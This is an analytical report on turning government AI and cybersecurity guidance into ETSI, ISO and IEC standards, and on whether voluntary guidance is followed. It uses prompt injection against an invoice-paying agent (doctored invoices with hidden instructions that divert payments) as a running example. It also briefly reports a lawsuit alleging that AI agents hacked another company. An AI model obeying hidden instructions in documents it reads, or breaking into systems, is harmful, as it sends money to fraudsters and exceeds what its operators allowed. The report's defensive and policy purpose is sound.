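A standards committee can save years by starting from a text that a government has already drafted and put out for comment. Britain has taken two voluntary codes to ETSI, and each became a European Standard in under two years. An American cybersecurity framework took longer to get into ISO and IEC documents. Singapore brought its work on testing generative AI to ISO and IEC only in 2026.

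| Government text | First document from a standards body | Later document | Time to the later document |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code for connected devices, October 2018 | ETSI TS 103 645, February 2019 | ETSI EN 303 645, June 2020 | 20 months |
| UK code for AI security, January 2025 | ETSI TS 104 223, April 2025 | ETSI EN 304 223, December 2025 | 10 months |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework, February 2014 | ISO/IEC TR 27103, 2018 | ISO/IEC TS 27103, February 2026 | 12 years |
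| Singapore's AI testing tools, from 2022 | ISO/IEC 42119-8, announced April 2026 | None yet | Unfinished |

### Britain's code for connected devices

In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code for makers of internet-connected household devices, such as cameras, baby monitors and smart speakers. Many manufacturers gave every unit of a model the same password, so an attacker who learned it could get into devices in thousands of homes. The first three of the code's 13 short guidelines covered default passwords, a public contact for reporting security flaws, and software updates.

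ETSI issued a Technical Specification based on the code four months later and a full European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The password rule became more exact. Under the code, every device password had to be unique, and no reset could restore a universal default. The European Standard also accepts a password that the user chooses, which suits a device that ships without one. It requires manufacturers to generate pre-installed passwords in a way that makes automated attacks harder. Without that requirement, a company could have met the rule with "camera0001", "camera0002" and so on.

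In August 2021 ETSI published a test specification, TS 103 701, which describes how a laboratory should check each provision. By then other governments were using the standard too, including Singapore, which had based a security label for consumer devices on it in 2020.

Voluntary uptake was slow. HP and Centrica Hive, a maker of smart thermostats, pledged to follow the code when it came out. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, checks each year what share of companies making connected products give the public a way to report security flaws, as the second guideline recommends. It found that 9.7% did in 2018, shortly before the code appeared, 18.9% in 2020 and 27.1% in 2022, four years after the code. The foundation surveys companies around the world, and by 2022 manufacturers could also see that a law was coming, so the British code can explain only part of the rise.

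The government announced in January 2020 that it would legislate. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and the duties took effect on 29 April 2024, five and a half years after the code. They cover only the first three of the 13 guidelines, and the third in a weaker form, because a manufacturer has to tell buyers how long it will provide security updates but can choose a short period.

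A manufacturer that meets certain clauses of EN 303 645 is treated as complying with the British law. The regulations also state the duties directly, so they would have worked without the standard. The standard mainly benefits companies that sell in several countries, which can use the same test results for a British legal duty and a Singaporean label.

### Ten months for the AI code

Britain followed the same plan for AI and moved faster. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on a draft code from May to August 2024. According to DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, 80% of respondents supported the plan to publish a voluntary code and then turn it into a standard. Many asked for more detail on how to implement it, and some doubted that companies could find people with the necessary skills.

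DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) came out on 31 January with 13 principles, one more than the draft, and an implementation guide. Officials wrote it with conversion into a standard in mind, using "shall" and "should" as standards bodies do. On the same day, DSIT (2025) announced that it would submit the code to ETSI's committee on securing AI.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), the Technical Specification based on the code, was complete by 15 April, 74 days after the code was published. An ETSI committee can approve a Technical Specification itself, but a European Standard needs a vote by national standards bodies. ETSI held the public enquiry and the vote together, from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and adopted the European Standard, EN 304 223, on the last day, 311 days after the code was published. ISO/IEC 27090, the guidance on attacks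 against AI systems, took at least three years and nine months.

The comparison somewhat overstates ETSI's speed, because the British government had done much of the work beforehand. The code built on guidelines for secure AI development that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023 and 19 international partners endorsed. The standard took about 25 months, counting from the publication of those guidelines.

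ETSI's members changed very little of the text. For example, the rule on what an AI system may access is identical in the code and the standard. They changed "UK consumers" to "consumers" and added a note explaining how the standard's roles relate to those in the EU's AI Act. One definition in ETSI (2025) still refers to "the voluntary Code".

The European Standard's most useful change was to move 21 outside documents to a list of background reading. The April specification had listed all 21 as necessary for applying it, including security frameworks from Google and Cisco and a beta version of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. A vendor could reasonably have asked whether conformity meant following a competitor's policy.

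So most of the negotiation over the content happened in London, before ETSI received the text. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reports that the British documents received feedback from hundreds of organisations and from government departments in over 20 countries. But the British government alone decided which comments to accept.

ETSI also calls EN 304 223 a "global" standard. ETSI has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries and encourages adoption everywhere, but only European bodies voted on the text. Neither British code has become an international standard in the sense of one adopted by ISO, IEC or ITU.

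Adoption as a European Standard has consequences that guidance lacks. Britain could not have made another country withdraw its own advice, but ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for national standards bodies to publish or endorse EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

### What the standard requires of an agent

By my count, 49 of the 72 provisions in EN 304 223 use "shall". None mentions agents, tools or delegated authority, although the introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Several general provisions would still help secure an agent.

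The most relevant one limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those "required for functionality" and calls for a risk assessment of them. This is the principle of least privilege, and it applies directly to the agent that pays invoices. It also shows that the word "shall" does not make a requirement testable. The agent needs permission to make payments, but two auditors could disagree about whether it needs permission to pay an account that nobody has approved. New suppliers appear every month, and the vendor may say that the product would be useless without that permission.

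In the six agencies' example, a company connected a scheduling tool to its customer support agent without a proper review. Other provisions of the standard would have helped that company. The standard requires a security risk assessment for any external component, and a new review of threats whenever someone adds a configuration option. Operators must also log what the system and its users do, test the system before deploying it, and keep a tested plan for incidents.

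The standard is weaker on human approval than the May guidance. It recommends that developers and operators build in the means for people to oversee the system (*should*), but requires them to support oversight with technical measures (*shall*) only if they have chosen oversight as a control against a risk. A company could therefore conform even if its agent releases every payment without human approval, which the six agencies advise against. The standard also has no provisions on separate identities for agents, expiring credentials or what one agent may ask another to do.

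ETSI's companion specification, TS 104 216, explains how to evaluate systems against EN 304 223. Evaluators can use it to check that a risk assessment or an inventory exists, but it can hardly supply a limit on payments that the standard leaves out. ETSI's next step is a report that will apply the principles to generative AI, focusing on deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright rather than such limits (ETSI, 2026).

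### The Cybersecurity Framework at ISO

A government's vocabulary can spread without becoming a requirement, as the American case shows. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014 as voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. It sorted security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For the invoice agent, listing its credentials would come under "identify", and cancelling them after a fraud would come under "respond".

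In 2018, ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 27103, on how existing international standards fit into a framework of this kind. In 2021, they published a specification on how to develop such frameworks. In 2022, they revised ISO/IEC 27002, the main international catalogue of security controls, and labelled each control with one or more of the same five concepts.

ISO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), or TS 27103, replaced the technical report in February 2026. As a Technical Specification it ranks higher than the report, but it is still guidance. It states that a framework "should" consist of the five functions, and an annex matches subdivisions of each function to clauses in ISO and IEC standards. A company cannot obtain a meaningful certificate for sorting its work under the five functions, but it could use the annex to find which clauses of ISO/IEC 27001, a certifiable standard, belong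 under each.

The conversion also locked in an old version of the American text. In February 2024, NIST added a sixth function, "govern", to cover matters such as who in an organisation is responsible for security. The ISO/IEC document, published two years later, has only five functions. It defines "protect" as safeguarding the delivery of "critical infrastructure services", a phrase from NIST's 2014 edition that NIST had shortened to "critical services" by 2018. ISO and IEC said the main reason for the new edition was to align it with their own 2022 catalogue.

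An added annex describes a different framework, drawn from Japanese guidelines for company executives. An international committee has reason to show that more than one country's approach is adequate. Doing so makes the standard more acceptable abroad but slightly less useful as a single common scheme.

### Singapore's proposal on testing

Singapore went directly to ISO and IEC. On 20 April 2026 it announced ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. Benchmarking means giving different systems the same tasks and comparing their scores. In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave.

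Indiplomacy (2026) reports that the project builds on tools from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, including the testing toolkit AI Verify and methods for testing applications based on large language models. The announcement coincided with the ISO/IEC AI subcommittee's meeting in Singapore, which drew more than 250 experts from over 35 countries.

Singapore had two advantages. First, Enterprise Singapore, which helped to organise the meeting, is a government agency that also represents the country at ISO, so the state could propose the work without first persuading a private standards body. Second, the proposal covered methods that people had already tried on real products. A committee can discuss a procedure more productively when someone has used it and can report what went wrong.

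The text is still a project, although it was announced as a new international standard. On a three-year timetable, it would appear in 2029. It also covers generative AI in general. A red team testing a chatbot looks mainly at what it writes, while a test of the invoice agent has to include a mailbox, a payment interface and a way to see whether money moved. The committee could add such tests, but the proposal was not based on Singapore's separate framework for governing agents, published three months earlier.

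### Shortcuts at ISO and IEC

Singapore's project will go through the ordinary stages. ISO and IEC also have shortcuts for texts that already exist.

Under the fast-track procedure, a national standards body or an approved partner organisation submits an existing standard directly for the enquiry vote, the fourth of the six main stages. This skips the years in which experts write and discuss drafts. For ISO/IEC 27090, those early stages took between 27 and 39 months. The remaining stages took 18 months, so a fast-tracked text on agents could still need well over a year at the same pace.

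JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, has a second shortcut, for specifications from outside groups such as industry consortia. Once JTC 1 approves a group as a submitter, the group can put its publicly available specifications to a vote, and those that pass become full international standards. The term is confusing because ISO also uses "Publicly Available Specification" for a provisional document of its own.

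The OpenID Foundation, an industry group, used this route for OpenID Connect, which lets people log in to one service with an account from another. JTC 1 turned nine of the foundation's specifications into international standards in 2024, ten years after the first of them was finished. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, did the same in 2021 with SPDX, a format for listing a program's components. The Model Context Protocol, the most widely used way of connecting agents to tools, has been under the Linux Foundation since December 2025, so it could become an international standard without any government proposing it.

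A shortcut works best with a text that people already use and few oppose. Ecma International, a partner organisation, put Microsoft's Office file formats on the fast track in December 2006. The text ran to about 6,000 pages, and national bodies had months to examine material that a normal committee would have discussed for years. They rejected it in the first vote, sent in thousands of comments and approved a revised version in 2008. Four countries then appealed without success.

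A national body could propose EN 304 223 for the fast track with ETSI's agreement. It is 16 pages long, so it would be much easier to examine, but members outside Europe would be voting on principles they had little part in drafting. ITU offers another route, since its new focus group on trust and identity accepts contributions from anyone with relevant expertise.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

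The United States has the most active government programme aimed at standards for agents. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 under its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests AI models for security weaknesses. NIST described three pillars:

- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines to inform the standards that industry develops. It also works to keep the United States in a leading position at international bodies.
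- **Open protocols.** NIST tries to remove obstacles to protocols that let agents from different makers work together, and the National Science Foundation pays for work on open-source software.
- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity and how to evaluate their security.

The programme began with a request for information on agent security, which CAISI published in January with answers due by 9 March. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), CAISI asked which threats are unique to agents, where existing security methods fall short, how to limit and monitor an agent's access, and how to measure an agent's security. The question about measurement matters most for a future standard, because without an agreed measure a committee can only write recommendations.

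A concept paper on identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), followed on 5 February. It proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST asked the public how agents differ from other software, what information should identify an agent, and how existing standards might need to change. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* lists the candidate standards, including OpenID Connect, the Model Context Protocol and OAuth, the specification for granting limited access to an account.

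The project leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first. It would cover the company's own invoice agent but not a supplier's agent that writes in to chase a late payment. Starting with internal agents is sensible because a company controls the identities of its own software. International standards would add most for outside agents, where two organisations that have never dealt with each other need a common way to check an agent's authority.

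CAISI also planned online listening sessions in April for finance, health care and education. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised clients to take part early because NIST's voluntary frameworks often end up influencing procurement rules and regulators' expectations.

### What has come out of it

NIST has since published several texts on agents. In August, Fisher (2026) began a series of NIST posts on agent identity with *Back to the Future*. Drawing on public comments on the concept paper, Fisher concludes that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades. Booth (2026) and three co-authors continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The same month, NIST, CISA and the NSA issued their ten practices for incidents.

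The November draft catalogue of attacks is probably the closest to something a standards committee could use. NIST (2026) describes it as focused on attacks on agents and adds a new index of them, so that other documents can cite a particular attack precisely. Hamin and her co-authors intend the terms to inform other standards. If a British test report and a Korean one cite the same entry for an instruction hidden in an invoice, a reader can tell that the two laboratories tested for the same attack.

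NIST has not announced submitting any of these texts to ISO, IEC or ITU. It has little to submit yet, because the catalogue is still open for comment and the work on identity has so far produced posts and a proposal for a demonstration. NIST also can't submit a text to ISO on its own, because ANSI, a private organisation, represents the United States there. A proposal would need the support of the American experts who advise ANSI.

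But NIST's documents can influence a standard without a formal submission. EN 304 223 refers to the 2023 edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks and to its AI Risk Management Framework, and ETSI has mapped the standard's requirements to a newer NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity. In practice, "inform" may mean this kind of borrowing. The drawback is that the standards committee chooses what to borrow and when. The 2023 edition came out before most companies had AI agents, and the reference to it will stay in the European Standard until ETSI revises the standard.

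CAISI's instructions from the Commerce Department may make a formal proposal harder. They include a duty to "ensure dominance of U.S. AI standards", which could put off other members of a committee where each country has one vote.

### What converts easily

The British codes became ETSI standards quickly, partly because each provision was short, numbered and addressed to a named group, such as developers or operators. ETSI's members could accept or amend one provision without reopening the others. The six agencies' guidance on agents would need far more work, because its 108 practices are mixed in with explanations and invented cases, and many have no clear test. A sponsor could start with the 25 or so practices that an outside auditor could check and leave the rest as advice.

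Someone also has to do that work. British officials wrote the code and an implementation guide and took both to ETSI. No government has publicly offered to do the same for the six-agency guidance, and each of the six agencies may reasonably wait for another to begin.

Once a standard is adopted, its test specification seems to matter most. ETSI published the test specification for its connected-device standard 14 months after the standard itself, and it gave laboratories in different countries a common procedure. ISO/IEC TS 27103 has no comparable specification, and little of its wording can be tested.

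If a government gave ETSI a finished code for agents on 4 January 2027, and ETSI moved as fast as it did with the British AI code, a Technical Specification would be ready by 19 March and a European Standard by 11 November. The European Standard would be ready ten months before the earliest plausible date for a new ISO standard and three weeks before the EU's postponed duties for high-risk AI begin. But no government has such a code, and the British AI code took more than eight months from the start of its consultation to publication. The European Standard would also give no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cited it.

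### What gets lost

Standards based on government guidance rarely include its advice against using a product, such as the six agencies' suggestion to ask whether a task needs an agent at all. The closest provision in EN 304 223 requires a company considering whether to create an AI system to document the problem it wants to solve and the security risks. A company can meet this requirement even if its documented reason is poor.

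Governments also give up some freedom to change their guidance. DSIT promised to update its code and guide to mirror ETSI's versions, which spares companies from comparing two sets of texts. Suppose DSIT wanted to add a rule that agents must have credentials that expire. It could change the code at once, but the code would then differ from the standard. Or it could ask ETSI to revise the standard first, which would require another enquiry and another vote by national bodies. The last round took three months even though hardly anyone wanted to change the text.

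## Do organisations follow voluntary guidance?

No one has reliably counted how many organisations follow the six agencies' guidance on agents, and most surveys of agent security come from companies that sell security products. There is better evidence on what agent developers disclosed shortly before the guidance appeared and on how well AI companies have kept earlier promises. The best argument that guidance can be enough is that an American security framework spread widely without being an international standard.

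### What agent developers disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that anyone could use, that could make at least three tool calls on their own, and that either attracted wide public interest or came from a major company. The list includes ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio.

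They filled in 45 fields for each agent, eight of them on safety. Seven of them did the coding, each handling certain fields for all the agents, which kept the judgements consistent. A second person reviewed every entry, and the team settled discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350. They relied on public information and did not test the products. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

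No information was found for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with 227 of all 1,350 entries (17%). Developers refer to a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for 15 of the 30 agents. They disclose no results from their own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about external testing was found for 23. Only four agents have a published safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

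Several of the fields match controls that the agencies later recommended:

| Control | Agents with public documentation of it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A detailed trace of its actions | 10 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Limits on what its tools may do | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Cryptographic signatures on its web requests | 1 |

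The six agencies published the guidance four months after the cut-off date for these figures, so the figures are a baseline for a later count and can't show that developers ignored it. They also measure what developers disclose, and a developer may isolate its agent without saying so. A large bank can ask about this under a confidentiality agreement, but a small firm probably has to rely on the same web pages as the researchers.

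The agent that pays invoices would most likely run on an enterprise platform, the category with the most missing safety information (66%, against 44% for chat products). Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms describe guardrails that customers can set up but mention no containment. Whether the agent meets the guidance therefore depends heavily on the company that configures it, and the Index does not cover those companies.

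Developers disclosed more about general security certificates and audits. Of the 30 agents, 25 have at least one documented compliance standard. Common ones include ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, an American type of audit report on a company's controls. Business customers routinely ask for these, which probably explains why developers pay for them. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed.

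*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report published in August 2026, lists *Careful adoption* and Singapore's framework among the reputable guidance for organisations that deploy agents. This shows that other writers have noticed the agencies' work, but not whether any company has reduced an agent's permissions.

### Earlier promises to governments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments on AI with the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored their public conduct against a rubric. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, each scored at least 60%.

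The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research that found that companies were most committed to marking the origin of AI-generated content and least committed to securing their model weights. Secrecy may explain part of that gap, since a company has good reason not to publish how it guards its weights. A low score means outsiders saw little evidence that a company kept its word, though it may have done so.

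The government never set up a way to monitor the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in 2023. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended them to stay in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, which could take years.

Twenty companies made further commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, including a promise to publish a safety framework. It is easy to check whether a company has published one. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

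It is harder to tell whether the other companies follow the frameworks they published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and gave them low scores. The paper acknowledges that low scores may be natural in a young field, but it also found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them.

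All these companies had made a public promise. A company that ignores the six agencies' guidance breaks no such promise, so compliance with the guidance could easily be lower.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page document known as both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors. The controls should ensure, among other things, that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

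The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment to convene the directors' committee is also weaker, as the companies only "will aim" to do so by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

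Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

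Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects more narrowly that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the objection is correct. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* calls the accord voluntary safety standards, but the "minimum internal standards" due in January could differ from one company to the next.

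The accord is at least public. In August the administration and leading AI companies agreed on a separate voluntary framework for government review of new models, but the government did not publish it, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked the President to release the framework. Until he does, outsiders cannot judge whether a company is following it.

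### How the Cybersecurity Framework spread

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has a much better record. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of American organisations were using it in 2015, a year after publication, and predicted 50% by 2020. In a 2016 survey of 338 American security professionals, 29% said their organisation used it. The security vendor Tenable sponsored that survey, but the result is close to Gartner's 2015 estimate. Neither figure separates organisations that rebuilt their defences around the framework from those that only changed how they described them.

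There is little official data on adoption. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, looked at the use of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors it was written for. In February 2022, eight years after the framework was published, GAO reported that the responsible agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three sectors, taken first steps towards doing so in four, and not started in the other nine.

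Still, the framework became a common vocabulary, partly because many future users had already debated the text at five public workshops NIST held while drafting it in 2013. It also helped that the framework pointed to existing standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, for the detailed controls, so a company already certified to that standard could adopt the framework without discarding any work.

In May 2017, Executive Order 13800 required the head of every federal agency to use NIST's framework to manage cybersecurity risk, and to report on that risk management within 90 days. The order did not apply to companies, but those that sold to agencies now had customers that organised their security around the framework's five functions.

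The framework became useful for audits, bank examinations and insurance applications without needing a vote at ISO. The American accountants' institute matched its SOC 2 criteria to the framework, and federal bank examiners did the same with their assessment tool. A company that has worked through the framework can also fairly easily answer cyber insurers' questions about backups, access controls and incident response plans.

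### Laws that reward following guidance

Some American states went further and gave companies a legal benefit for following named frameworks.

| State | In force since | Benefit after a data breach |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | November 2018 | A defence against negligence and similar claims |
| Utah | May 2021 | A similar defence |
| Connecticut | October 2021 | Usually no punitive damages |
| Iowa | July 2023 | A defence like Ohio's |
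| Texas | September 2025 | No punitive damages for firms with fewer than 250 employees |

If a hacker steals personal records from a company in Ohio and the people affected sue it for careless security, the company can defeat the claim by proving that it had a written security programme that "reasonably" conformed to a framework on the state's list. How much the programme must include depends on the company's size and resources and on how sensitive the data is. If NIST revises the framework, the company has a year to update its programme. The scheme is optional, and a company that does not qualify can still argue that it took reasonable care.

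Ohio's list includes the Cybersecurity Framework, two other NIST publications and the ISO/IEC 27000 family, so for this purpose the law treats American government guidance and an international standard as equals. This is probably the clearest example of guidance substituting for a standard, although a company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate may find it easier to prove its case.

The defence would do little for the owner of the invoice agent, because it covers breaches of personal information and an agent that pays a fraudster may not have leaked any. Ohio's list also omits the six agencies' guidance. But it includes NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting it for single agents and groups of agents. If NIST does so, Ohio's law might come to cover agent security without a vote in the legislature, though a court would have to decide whether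 the adapted version counts.

Texas has applied the same idea to AI. Under a law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers a violation through an internal review can escape liability for it if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. However, the law mainly bans certain harmful uses of AI and has little to do with securing agents.

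### Guidance as evidence of reasonable care

Guidance can also matter in court without any such law. American courts sometimes use a test from a 1947 case, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Say an accounting firm uses an agent to pay a client's suppliers. A list of approved accounts would cost $5,000 a year to maintain, and without it there is a 2% chance each year that a fraudster diverts $1 million. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, so leaving out the list looks careless.

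The client's lawyer could use the six agencies' guidance to show that the firm should have known about prompt injection and that limiting an agent's access was a recognised precaution. But the lawyer would need an expert for the 2% estimate, because the guidance contains no such figures.

Showing that its competitors also ignored the guidance would not help the firm much. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tug owner lost barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind what is prudent. By the same reasoning, following the guidance would be evidence of care, but not conclusive evidence.

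Vague advice can help to show afterwards that a company was careless, but a regulator that wants to enforce it has to write something more exact. In 2015 an American appeals court ruled that the hotel company Wyndham had fair notice that poor data security could break the law. The court relied partly on a voluntary guidebook from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which advised against many of the practices at issue. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to maintain a "reasonable" security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do.

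With agents, it may also be unclear whom to sue. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees essential gaps in liability, especially for the companies that develop the models. Claimants can sometimes sue without arguing about reasonable care. For example, Duball reports that a class action against OpenAI over its agents' hacking of the AI company Hugging Face relies on a computer-access statute.

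### Does the case carry over to agents?

The Cybersecurity Framework had advantages that the guidance on agents mostly lacks so far.

| What helped the framework | Guidance on agents in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Free and adaptable to any organisation | Also true |
| Pointed to standards that companies already used | Partly true, since it refers to specifications such as OAuth 2, but no ISO/IEC standard sets requirements for agents |
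| One text with one owner | Several texts from different agencies |
| An order binding federal agencies | No comparable order |
| Auditors and regulators matched their own criteria to it | Only beginning |
| Named in state laws | Not named in the laws above |

This is partly a matter of age. The order came 39 months after the framework, and Ohio's law came after 57. At the same pace, a similar order would follow the six agencies' guidance in August 2029, and the first state law would follow in February 2031. An ISO standard proposed in January 2027 could well be finished by then. Guidance is quick to publish, but the incentives that made companies follow the framework took about as long to develop as a standard does.

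Governments could move faster this time because the laws and purchasing rules already exist and only need another document added to their lists, though governments would first have to choose which one. The May guidance is the broadest candidate, but if a legislature listed it, judges would have to decide what "reasonable conformity" with 108 practices means when only about 25 of them are clearly checkable.

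Buyers and vendors may adopt a private standard before governments act. Desai reports that the accountants' institute has joined with a company called AIUC to offer SOC 2 audits together with AIUC-1, a certification for agents that includes quarterly technical tests. If buyers start asking for AIUC-1, vendors will have a reason to comply, as they do with SOC 2. However, the scheme is private, and governments would have no control over its contents.

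### Outside the United States

NIST's framework spread beyond the United States. Italy based its national framework on it in 2015, and volunteers had translated it into 13 languages by 2024. The legal incentives to follow it did not extend abroad, because Executive Order 13800 binds American agencies and Ohio's defence applies to claims under Ohio law or in Ohio's courts.

A vendor in the EU has less to gain from American guidance. Nannini and colleagues say it has to work from the AI Act's own requirements, the draft harmonised standards and its own judgement. For the invoice agent, they point instead to the EU's data protection law, since invoices contain information about suppliers and staff. That law requires security measures that take account of the "state of the art". The vendor could cite the six agencies' guidance as evidence of the state of the art, but a regulator could disagree.

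Britain's experience suggests that offering a certificate does not guarantee that organisations will follow guidance. Since 2014 the government has run Cyber Essentials, which certifies organisations that have basic security controls in place, and has required it for some public contracts. In its 2024 cybersecurity survey, 12% of businesses had heard of the scheme and about 3% followed it. Britain's code for connected devices also spread slowly until a law was on the way.

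### Did security improve?

There is much less evidence on whether guidance made anyone safer. In 2020 the GAO interviewed 12 organisations that used the Cybersecurity Framework, and they reported varying degrees of improvement, for example in identifying risks. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and the organisations were assessing themselves. In 2022 the GAO found that the responsible agencies had identified improvements, or begun looking for them, in only five of the 16 sectors.

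Federal agencies had to use the framework, and their inspectors general grade them on its functions. For the 2020 financial year, the inspectors judged security programmes effective at only seven of 23 large civilian agencies. There is no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the agencies would have done even worse without the framework. But the result shows that an organisation can adopt a framework, report on it every year and still have poor security.

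American defence contractors are an even clearer example. Since the end of 2017, those that handle sensitive information have had to meet the 110 requirements of NIST's SP 800-171 under their contracts. At first they assessed themselves, and in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements. The Pentagon then designed a certification programme that uses outside assessors for many contractors, and began phasing it into contracts in November 2025. So a NIST publication can largely function as a standard within one country, but in this case that took exact requirements, a very powerful customer and about eight years.

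The most encouraging figure is from the British government, which reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Companies that seek a certificate are probably more careful to begin with, so the controls explain only part of the difference.

Incident counts will not settle whether the recommended controls make agents safer, because popular products attract more attackers and researchers, and transparent developers report more problems. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents they studied, including Claude Code, the only product with information in all eight safety fields. A fairer test would attack similar agents with the same doctored invoices, with and without the recommended controls, and compare how often they send money to the wrong account.

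## Can agent security be specified and tested well enough for a standard?

A committee that wanted to standardise a test that attacks agents with doctored invoices would have to decide which products to test, who plays the attacker, and how long a result stays valid for a product that keeps changing. The choice of attacker matters because the same agent can look safe or very unsafe depending on who attacks it. These problems mostly affect claims about how the language model behaves. The controls around the model are much easier to specify.

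### Which products count as agents?

Suppose a company sells a program that pays invoices by following a fixed sequence of steps. Ordinary code opens each PDF, a language model extracts the amount and account number, and ordinary code sends the payment. No person approves the payment, but the model never chooses the next step.

The program fits the description in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a post from NIST's AI testing centre first published in January 2025. The post describes agents as systems powered by large AI models that can "automate complex tasks on behalf of users". The program probably doesn't fit the description that Pustozerova and colleagues take from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions. Under that description, agents pursue goals rather than isolated tasks and act with little human involvement,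 "in particular, without step-by-step instructions", but this program has such instructions in its code.

Neither organisation was trying to set the scope of a standard. But a committee that borrowed the European wording would exclude a product that is still vulnerable to prompt injection, since a hidden line of text could make the model extract the wrong account number. The American wording would include that product, along with much other office software. The planned amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 may settle the question for ISO and IEC, but other bodies would not have to adopt it.

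A committee could avoid much of this argument by defining the standard's scope by what a product can do. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic task under EU law is to list its agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, rather than classify its architecture. A standard could likewise cover any software in which a language model's output can change the payee or the amount of a payment. That would include both the fixed program and the more independent invoice agent. The disagreement over definitions will cause delay and some confusion, but it doesn't prevent a standard.

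### Known attacks and new ones

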